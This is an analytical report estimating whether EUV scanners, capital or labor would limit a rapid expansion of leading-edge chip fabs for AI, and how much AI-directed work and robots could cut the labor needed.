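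Until recently, ASML wasn't expanding as fast as it could. Its capital spending fell from €2.1 billion in 2024 to €1.6 billion in 2025, and it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025. Patel thinks this is because the industry's suppliers, after many booms and busts, don't believe demand will be as large as AI companies describe. Each company in the chain therefore prepares for a little less than its customer wants. This makes past output a poor guide to maximum output, although Patel also expects a long delay between the decision to expand and the additional scanners.

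Chipmakers can also get more wafers out of each machine. ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, should process 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. Upgrades also speed up scanners already installed.

Chipmakers could also do without EUV. Chinese companies make 7-nanometer chips by exposing a layer several times with DUV scanners. A chip made this way does less computing, so the same total amount of computing takes more wafers. Doing without EUV would relieve the shortage of EUV scanners but would require more immersion DUV scanners, more fabs and more people to build and run them.

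Even 36 scanners would be only 3% of the roughly 1,200 tools in one of Intel's new Arizona cleanrooms, so the makers of the other machines would have to expand as well. Each of these makers is easier to replace, because several companies make most kinds of etching and deposition tools. But SEMI's forecast of 9% annual growth in equipment spending shows how little growth most of them are preparing for.

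### What the expansion would cost

At $25 billion to $35 billion per module, doubling leading-edge capacity would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. A hundred modules would cost $2.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and a tenfold expansion would cost $10 trillion to $14 trillion.

The terawatt's 84 logic modules would cost about $2.5 trillion, and its 105 memory fabs, at $20 billion each, another $2.1 trillion. A hundred packaging phases would bring the total close to $5 trillion. This agrees with Bernstein's total and with Tom's Hardware's range of $4 trillion to $5 trillion, but partly by luck, because Tom's Hardware counts more logic modules and far fewer memory fabs, and the two differences nearly cancel.

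The estimate of $30 billion per module is probably too high for Taiwan. In October TSMC kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That would pay for only two modules a year at $30 billion each. If half of the 25 plants that TSMC is building are logic modules and each takes three years, the company finishes about four a year, at an average of $15 billion. The true average must be higher, because most of the money is spent on tools near the end of a project and many of these projects have only begun. American fabs cost more. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for about four more US plants, some of them for packaging.

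Doubling capacity in three years would cost about $440 billion a year at $30 billion per module. That is seven times TSMC's budget, but less than its largest indirect customers, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, already spend. In March, SemiAnalysis forecast that the four would invest $600 billion in 2026, and their plans have grown since. Expanding capacity tenfold in five years would cost $2.4 trillion a year, or about 8% of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests annually.

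Chipmakers would spend $5 trillion over many years, and profits from the first fabs would help pay for later ones. TSMC, for example, expects about 57% of its revenue to be operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware considers $5 trillion nearly impossible to raise because it exceeds Nvidia's market value, which is a fair point about a single newcomer such as Terafab but a poor comparison for the whole industry.

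The data centers for the chips would cost much more than the fabs. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion, including the chips. By his wafer figures, one module makes enough chips for about five gigawatts a year, so its customers would have to spend around $250 billion a year to use all its output. If all the new modules made AI chips, doubling capacity would require $11 trillion of data centers a year. Increasing it tenfold would require almost $100 trillion a year, close to the annual output of the world economy.

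Prices would fall long before that, since a large part of the $50 billion is profit for Nvidia and its suppliers. But even at a fifth of today's price, the tenfold case would cost $20 trillion a year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year, so a buyer needs five years of rent to recover the $50 billion. Buyers would keep spending only if AI revenue grew enormously, as explosive-growth scenarios assume. If growth were slower, weak demand could end the expansion before scanners or workers ran short.

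Money also buys less when chipmakers all spend it at once. TSMC attributes part of the rise in its 2026 budget to higher prices for equipment and construction. ASML has completed price negotiations with its main customers and expects the full effect in 2028. If the number of scanners is fixed for the next two years, bigger budgets mostly affect which chipmakers get them.

### What higher pay can buy

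Wages are a small part of a fab's cost, so employers could raise them a great deal. If a construction worker costs $150,000 a year (an illustrative figure), 9,000 worker-years cost $1.35 billion, or 4.5% of a $30 billion module. Doubling construction pay would add another 4.5% to the module's cost. The increase would be 6% with the central estimate of 12,000 worker-years and 9% in the difficult case of 18,000.

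Doubling pay could save money if it helped a module open sooner. If an idle $30 billion module costs $500 million a month in depreciation, opening it four months earlier saves $2 billion, which is more than the extra $1.8 billion in pay for 12,000 worker-years.

The same is true of operating staff. Doubling their pay would add only about 5% to the combined yearly cost of staff and depreciation. At TSMC's 2025 rate of NT$4.33 million per employee, pay and benefits for about 90,000 people cost roughly $12 billion a year. The company's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies an operating profit of about $120 billion a year, so doubling everyone's pay would reduce that profit by only about a tenth.

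Higher pay can't buy experience quickly, as TSMC learned when it built its first American fab, WaferTech, in Washington State in the 1990s. The company already knew how to make chips and had plenty of money, yet it took four years to get the plant running normally, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Even then, its profit margin on identical products was 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan. Inexperience was not the only reason, as TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, also blamed costs and culture.

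TSMC brought construction companies to Arizona that it had worked with in Taiwan for a decade. Patel and colleagues believe that three of the five main contractors were Taiwanese. TSMC could have hired only American contractors and paid them more, but it would have had to teach them its methods during construction. Patel and colleagues also point out that a proposed fab in the United Arab Emirates might have slowed the Arizona project, because only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers can start up a fab abroad.

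Suppliers need experience too. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it leaves them to the gas company Linde. An outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC hasn't published the details, so it isn't clear whether better-trained people could have prevented it. But if hundreds of new fabs depended on new suppliers, there would be many more chances for such accidents.

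### Whether people or machines are the tighter limit

People in the industry disagree about how much labor would limit expansion. One engineer who develops AI systems for a US fab argues that technicians are not a serious limit. Entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, certificates up to a year and a full technician's degree two years, so training can expand when somebody pays for it. The engineer says the hard limits are scanner production and physical processes that can't be sped up. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, new equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults show up, and a single wafer can take months to pass through the fab.

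The argument about technicians is largely right, but it doesn't apply to the whole workforce. Graduates of short courses still need trainers, who are in limited supply, and no course can produce experienced tool installers or process engineers in two years.

The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV scanners as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, but only the yearly figure is right. At 65 a quarter, ASML would make 260 a year, enough for 26 modules, and scanners would hardly limit a doubling. The ranking is based on the yearly figure, so the mistake doesn't undermine it. The engineer would reconsider the ranking if ASML went from 65 to more than 200 scanners a year within two years, but its current plans would take it to 110 in that time.

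Physical waiting times limit how soon the first new fab can open but not how many can open together, because concrete can harden on a hundred sites at once. Hardening also takes only a month of a 38-month project. The longest delay is for a new production process, which typically needs one to two years of trial runs before enough of its chips work.

A fab that copies an existing process can start much faster. The head of TSMC's American operations said in October 2024 that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for over two years, and that Arizona began with small chips, which are easier to make without defects. Waiting times make a one-year doubling impossible but matter much less over five years.

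Tom's Hardware treats both people and scanners as limits and finds it hard to imagine where Terafab could get 300,000 skilled employees. That is a serious objection for a company with no fabs of its own. In October, TSMC said it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted on operating any such plant itself. TSMC has commercial reasons to want control, but the talks suggest that Terafab lacks experienced operators more than buildings or money.

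The objection is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the chipmaking countries have enough people and an expansion over five to ten years leaves time to train many of them. SEMI and other industry bodies also describe labor as a limit, but their projections mostly assume that pay and training will stay as they are today.

### The labor inside the tools

Building an EUV scanner takes a great deal of specialized work. Of the four main parts Patel describes, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another American plant makes the stage that holds the chip pattern, and European factories make the wafer stage and the optics. Each scanner has about 18 mirrors, all nearly perfect, so making 65 scanners a year takes almost 1,200 mirrors. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer, where engineers rebuild and test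 it again over many months.

ASML has about 44,000 employees and, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, 5,100 suppliers. Tom's Hardware suggests that making 70 times as many scanners might require a workforce as large as Foxconn's or Walmart's, but that applies only if ASML had to deliver all 12,600 scanners in a single year.

A hundred modules in five years would be more manageable. If each module needs ten EUV scanners and memory makers take a little under half of ASML's output, ASML would have to raise its EUV production about twelvefold. Assuming half of its staff works on tasks that grow with output and the other half on research and administration, it would need about 290,000 people without any gain in efficiency. It would need about 165,000 if labor per scanner fell as fast as it did for Liberty ships, by about 16% with each doubling of output. ASML is planning for some growth, with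 a project near its headquarters that could double its workforce there.

The hardest group to expand may be very small. Patel guesses that the optics company Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on EUV, all highly specialized, and says that nobody can train random people for this work quickly. If training takes four years and each specialist teaches one newcomer at a time, the group can grow by about 19% a year. With two newcomers each, it can grow by 32%, close to the 30% that ASML plans for its scanners. The match is a coincidence, since the training time and the number of trainees are both assumptions. But the hundred modules would require growth of 65% a year. With one newcomer per specialist, that would mean training people in about 17 months, unless each specialist could produce far more mirrors.

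ASML and Zeiss could probably make the work easier to teach by dividing it up, as wartime employers did. They have had little reason to do so while making 65 machines a year. They would also need new cleanrooms and their own specialized machines, so better training alone wouldn't remove the limit.

### The three inputs side by side

The table shows how fast each input would have to grow. The scanner figures are based on ten EUV machines per module, a starting output of 65 machines in 2026, and 54% of scanners going to leading-edge logic. That 54% is the share of ASML's equipment revenue that came from all logic chipmakers in the third quarter of 2026. The figures leave out the months between a scanner's delivery and its use in production, so the required growth is if anything too low. Fab spending covers only logic modules, at $30 billion each. The number of builders is a multiple of the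 63,000 in the worked example.

| Case | EUV scanners for logic | Growth in ASML's EUV output per year | Fab spending per year | Peak number of builders | Growth in operating staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 5 years | 440 | 32% | $260 billion | 1.4 times | 15% |
| Doubling in 3 years | 440 | 91% | $440 billion | 2 times | 26% |
| 100 modules in 10 years | 1,000 | 18% | $300 billion | 2 times | 13% |
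| 100 modules in 5 years | 1,000 | 65% | $600 billion | 4 times | 27% |
| Tenfold in 10 years | 3,960 | 43% | $1.2 trillion | 10 times | 26% |
| Tenfold in 5 years | 3,960 | 130% | $2.4 trillion | 18 times | 58% |

**Doubling** chip manufacturing over five years would be only slightly faster than SEMI's forecast, and ASML's planned growth of 30% a year would nearly cover it if it continued after 2028. No input would clearly run out. Over three years, scanners are the most likely limit, because ASML would have to almost double its output every year, while the number of builders would only have to double once. This ranking has perhaps a 70% chance of being right. If each module needs six EUV scanners, ASML's output would have to grow by only 54% a year, and a shortage of experienced tool installers could be just as serious.

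If companies want a hundred modules within five years, scanners would again run out first, and this is somewhat more certain. The wartime shipyards show that the number of builders can grow fourfold in a few years, and there would be enough trainers for operating staff to grow by 27% a year. ASML would have to increase its scanner output by 65% a year for five years, or by 44% if each module needs six scanners. It will come close to that in 2026, but from a low level and after years of caution. Over ten years, none of labor, tools or capital has to run out, and the expansion depends mostly on whether customers keep buying the chips.

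If chip manufacturing had to expand tenfold in five years, every input would fall short. ASML would have to more than double its scanner output each year, or double it if memory makers got no scanners. Scanners would almost certainly stop the expansion first, but removing that limit would help very little, because the industry would then need 18 times as many builders within two years, most of them with no experience of fabs. If the expansion took ten years, scanners would still be the most likely first limit, with a probability of perhaps 60%. The main alternative is capital, since AI companies would have to find many trillions of dollars a year for data centers. Labor would be a close third, and it would become a more likely first limit if ASML could grow by 40% or 50% a year for a decade.

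## How far AI direction and robots would reduce the need for people

AI that directs human workers might cut the labor needed to build a fab by a third to two-thirds. Robots could eventually cut it much further, but manufacturers would first have to make hundreds of thousands of capable ones. The robots on trial in 2026 can't yet do the delicate work where fabs are shortest of people. Neither AI direction nor robots would multiply chip output unless the makers of scanners and other tools also sped up production.

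### AI that directs people

AI direction could spread first because it needs few new machines. In the Forethought paper *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine workers wearing a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI system can watch them work and advise them. The same system could follow everyone on a site and change the plan when a delivery is late. They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

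| Source of the gain | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | studies of how much output varies between workers, mostly in manual jobs |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 times | studies of how much productivity varies between firms |
| More people in manual work | about 2 times | a guess at how many office workers would switch |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. They call their work a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

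The estimate for workers is based on a study in which one standard deviation of performance was about 20% of the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker, or 1.9 times based on a similar study. Only about one worker in 740 performs that well, so a factor of two means that AI would make everyone slightly more productive than today's best workers.

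For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers, which imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They don't go beyond two standard deviations because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. The third factor has the least support. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, and some people who lose an office job would rather retire or live on less than work on a building site.

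In the worked example, 1.05 million builders are at work when capacity doubles every year. The first two factors would cut that number to a sixth, or about 175,000. The third would give companies more people to hire from, but wouldn't change how many builders the industry needs.

This productivity gain happens only once, while the number of builders in this case keeps doubling. A sixfold gain would offset about two and a half years of that growth, and a twofold gain would offset only one year.

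### Why fab crews would probably gain less

A sixfold gain is probably too much to expect. Forethought itself lowers the figure to between two and four times when it estimates how fast factories could produce more factories, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The firms that build fabs are also better than average, so part of the gap between average and excellent firms has already closed. TSMC picks contractors it has worked with for years, and they plan the work closely because delays are expensive. The first two factors overlap too, since some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers.

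The fall in labor per Liberty ship showed that even closely managed projects can leave plenty of room for improvement. Building a fab takes 38 months in the United States and about 20 in Taiwan. If labor hours differ by the same ratio, an American crew that learned to work like a Taiwanese one would be almost twice as productive, but the Taiwanese crew would gain little.

Much of the gain would come from less waiting. Suppose a pipefitter spends 40% of a shift fitting pipe, and the rest walking, looking for parts and waiting for another crew to leave the room. If better planning raised that share to 60%, the pipefitter would finish 50% more work without becoming more skilled. Such planning would help most during the crowded months of tool installation.

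In a very fast expansion, part of the gain from AI direction would only make up for workers' inexperience. The worked example assumes 9,000 worker-years per module. If novice crews would otherwise need 18,000 and AI direction halved that, the industry would still need the example's 1.05 million builders.

A productivity gain of 1.5 to 3 times, measured against the central estimate of 12,000 worker-years, seems reasonable for fab construction. Annual doubling would then take 470,000 to 930,000 builders instead of 1.4 million. With a threefold gain, the five-year tenfold expansion would need the number of builders to grow sixfold within two years instead of 18-fold. Sixfold is about the growth American shipyards managed at their best.

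### Faster training

AI direction might ease the shortage of operators more by shortening their training. If AI halved the 15 months of training assumed earlier, the growth that existing fabs can support would rise from about 31% a year to 71%, above the 58% that the five-year tenfold expansion requires. A new technician with a headset could open an etching chamber while the system checked each step, and an experienced colleague could supervise several new technicians at once.

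The system would first have to learn what technicians know but haven't written down, using tool data and recordings of repairs from working fabs. Chipmakers guard this information closely, and most don't allow camera phones in their cleanrooms. Chipmakers would probably have to develop the systems themselves or give a supplier much more access than they do now.

AI could also take over much of the engineers' work, since a lot of it is analysis. In McKinsey's 2026 projection for the United States, engineers make up 55% of the additional chip workers needed. If they made up the same share of a module's 2,000 employees, and AI did three-quarters of their work, the module would need fewer than 1,200 people. Reducing the need for engineers would help more than reducing the need for the same number of other workers, because engineers take the longest to train.

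### What robots do in fabs today

Machines already carry the wafers in a modern fab, so the remaining work for robots is mostly inspection, maintenance and repair. Inspection is the furthest along. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries (2026) report that two four-legged Spot robots in Singapore completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and mid-November. The robots work in the sub-fab, the level below the cleanroom that holds pumps and other support equipment, and finished 99% of their missions.

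That is about 390 inspections a day. If each would take a person two minutes, including the walk, the two robots do about 13 hours of human work a day, slightly more than two full-time jobs. Their main value may be in finding faults earlier, but a fab would need a great many of them to replace a noticeable share of its staff.

Maintenance robots do more demanding work, but only a few tasks so far. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* describes a mobile robot arm that the toolmaker Lam Research built for its etching machines, with exchangeable attachments for three maintenance tasks. It installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as a person. Lam has put one into a customer's production fab, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. But robots of this type need a person to direct them, so they make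 a technician's work more precise without replacing the technician.

Fine handwork is still the main obstacle. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said in Semiconductor Engineering that fitting an O-ring (a rubber seal) into a tool or driving a screw remained a significant challenge for robots. The article seems to date from 2024, and robot hands have improved since then, but a technician makes these movements dozens of times in one repair.

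Chipmakers are only starting to find out whether humanoid robots can do such work. GlobalFoundries will begin testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas in early 2027, first to find tasks that might suit it. Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team to automate the jobs that still need human hands, according to the Korean trade paper ETNews in *삼성 "반도체 공장 무인화"… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, reports that the company will show its first in-house humanoid in January. Samsung wants to turn all of its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, but that target covers phones and appliances as well as chips and includes no figure for how many jobs robots would do.

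The largest announced deployment of humanoid robots in chip fabs is STMicroelectronics' plan to use more than 100 over the next few years, reported in Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. The robots will load wafer carriers into machines in fabs designed decades ago. Specialized equipment already does this job in new ones, so the plan is weak evidence of how far humanoids would reduce the need for people in advanced fabs.

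A trial outside the chip industry gives an idea of how reliable humanoid robots are. Siemens (2026) tested one in a German electronics factory, where it moved 60 containers an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a container. At that pace, a 90% success rate would mean about six failures an hour. Failures would do more harm in chipmaking, where a badly seated seal can contaminate a chamber, than in moving empty containers.

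The problem gets worse with long tasks. Suppose a repair has 50 steps and one mistake spoils it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 61% of its repairs. To complete 95%, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can tolerate a higher error rate per step, so the ability to check work may matter as much as dexterity.

Deploying robots also requires scarce specialists. Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka told Semiconductor Engineering that the biggest challenge was finding integrators who understand both mobile robots and chipmaking. If hundreds of fabs needed robots at once, these integrators would be as hard to find as tool installers are now.

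### What machines do on the building site

Fab builders already use machines for one of their most exacting jobs, welding the steel tubes that carry very pure gases. In orbital welding, a clamp holds the tube while a motor drives an electric arc around the joint at a programmed speed. This makes smoother, more consistent welds than welding by hand. But a person still has to cut the tube squarely, line up the ends, fill the tube with protective gas and inspect the result. Builders have used this method for decades, so the labor figures for Arizona already reflect the labor it saves.

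Other construction machines also each do one narrow job. Some print the positions of walls and pipes on a concrete floor, others drill ceiling holes for pipe hangers, and excavators can dig a trench to a digital plan with the operator mostly supervising. None can carry a valve through a half-finished building, notice that a duct is in the way and work out a new route for the pipe.

Prefabrication avoids part of this problem because robots can work much more easily in a workshop than on a building site. The work is brought to a fixed spot, the lighting is good, and the same pipe rack design may be repeated a hundred times. Suppose contractors moved 30% of a module's 12,000 worker-years into workshops and did that work with half the labor. The total would fall to 10,200. If robots then did three-quarters of the workshop labor, it would fall to about 8,900, or 26% below the original 12,000.

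Builders could probably achieve that without humanoid robots, though they would need standard designs and several years to equip the workshops. Most of the labor saved would be in repetitive piping and ductwork. Tool installation, where the shortage is worst, would still need nearly as many people on site because the connections vary. Automation could therefore shrink the total crew considerably but barely ease that shortage.

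### How soon there could be enough robots

Robots that could do everything a builder does would change these numbers completely, but only once there were enough of them. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly such robots could double their own number. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

The first way compares factories' annual output with the value of the factories themselves. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (Forethought gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, the sector would need about two years to produce as much equipment as it has. AI management might make it two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

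This calculation leaves out the cost of human labor, roughly half of the total, because robot factories could make up for it by running day and night. That works for ordinary factories but not for fabs, which already run day and night.

The second way asks how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its own cost:

- A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work.
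- If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.
- New factories take longer than that to build, and they cost far more if they have to pay for themselves in a year rather than ten. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years.
- AI would also replace the paid planning and design work in a robot's cost. If that is half of the cost, the doubling time falls back to about a year.

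Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method. Their main text says it gives a doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while sales of popular goods such as smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in about two.

Even if the number of capable robots doubled every year, building enough of them would take years from a small start. Doubling chip capacity annually would require about 1.4 million builders, by the central estimate, and about 230,000 robots could do half of that work if each worked three shifts a day. Starting from 10,000 capable robots (an illustrative figure), manufacturers would need about four and a half years to reach 230,000, or nine years if the number doubled every two years. Robots working on fab sites would also be unavailable to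 help build more robots.

Experience would speed this up somewhat. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If that took three doublings, the wait would shrink from four and a half years to a little under four.

In 2026 the number of humanoid robots that can do skilled manual work is close to zero. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made, but most of those were machines such as SoftBank's Pepper, which greets customers and can't weld. Boston Dynamics (2026) began producing the commercial version of Atlas in January. It had already committed all the units planned for that year to its owner, Hyundai, and to Google DeepMind, and didn't plan to add other customers until early 2027.

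Carmakers could raise the starting number of robots quickly by converting their plants, as they did to build aircraft engines in the Second World War. But they would have a reason to convert them only once someone had a robot worth building in large numbers.

### An estimate from inside a fab

The Samsung engineer in the United States who ranked scanners ahead of technicians expects automation to have a far smaller effect. The engineer estimates that over the next two to three years, chip production would grow only 20 to 30% faster than it does now, even if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available tomorrow.

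That percentage applies to the growth rate, not to output, so leading-edge capacity would grow by about 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%. After three years, the industry would have the equivalent of 70 to 73 modules, only 8 to 11% more than the 65 it would have without the AI and robots.

The engineer thinks robots would add so little partly because single-purpose machines already do everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair, and do it more reliably than a humanoid could. The engineer also expects owners to want months of proof before they let a robot near expensive tools, since it might confuse two similar seals. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise a fab's output by less than 1%, mainly by spoiling fewer wafers.

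The engineer claims 70 to 80% confidence in the analysis of today's bottlenecks but much less in the assumptions about AI, and calls the 20 to 30% figure a guess based on personal experience. The guess is still useful because few people who write about explosive growth have worked in a fab.

The argument about maintenance is convincing for existing fabs, where robots would do more to save labor than to increase wafer output. But it barely covers what robots could do for construction. If robots doubled the number of modules that builders could finish each year, that would matter far more than a 1% gain in each module's output.

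### Why the two estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. A US fab takes 38 months to produce its first wafers, so in two or three years even unlimited labor could add very little beyond the fabs already under construction. Davidson and Hadshar describe what happens after robots can do all physical work, but give no date for that. An industry could grow only slightly faster for three years, and then the number of robots could start doubling every year. The engineer would object to the second part, but mostly because they think capable humanoids are extremely unlikely within ten years, which is a forecast about robotics rather than chipmaking.

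They also make different assumptions about toolmakers. The engineer expects AI to raise ASML's output only a little, because specialized suppliers have to expand and somebody has to assemble and test each machine. In Forethought's model, robots build the machines that build other machines, so toolmaking grows along with everything else.

The next table shows how many new logic modules ASML could equip if its output started at 65 EUV scanners in 2026, with ten scanners per module and 54% of scanners going to logic. The calculations are illustrative and exclude the time it takes to build the fabs.

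| Growth in EUV output | New modules equipped in 3 years | New modules equipped in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, ASML's current plans extended | 18 | about 190 |
| Doubling every two years | 22 | about 370 |
| Doubling every year | 49 | over 7,000 |

The first two rows hardly differ over three years but differ by a factor of two over ten. The first row's three-year growth is close to what SEMI already forecasts. The last row is far beyond any plausible demand for chips, so something other than scanners would stop the expansion long before it reached that level. The engineer's low estimate is therefore about right for the next three years under almost any assumption about robots, unless toolmakers speed up dramatically right away. It could be far too low over ten years.

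Forethought concedes that one kind of equipment could hold back all the others if its cost fell more slowly and nothing could replace it. EUV scanners are an obvious candidate. Robots that assemble other robots wouldn't automatically be able to make the scanners' nearly perfect mirrors. Machines already do much of the polishing, so people with experience of the process would still matter.

AI could still help with that much smaller group. If AI cut the assumed four years of training for Zeiss's optics specialists to two, their number could grow by 41% a year, the rate in the table's middle row, instead of 19%. Cutting two years from the training of a few hundred specialists might then add more fabs over a decade than replacing hundreds of thousands of builders.
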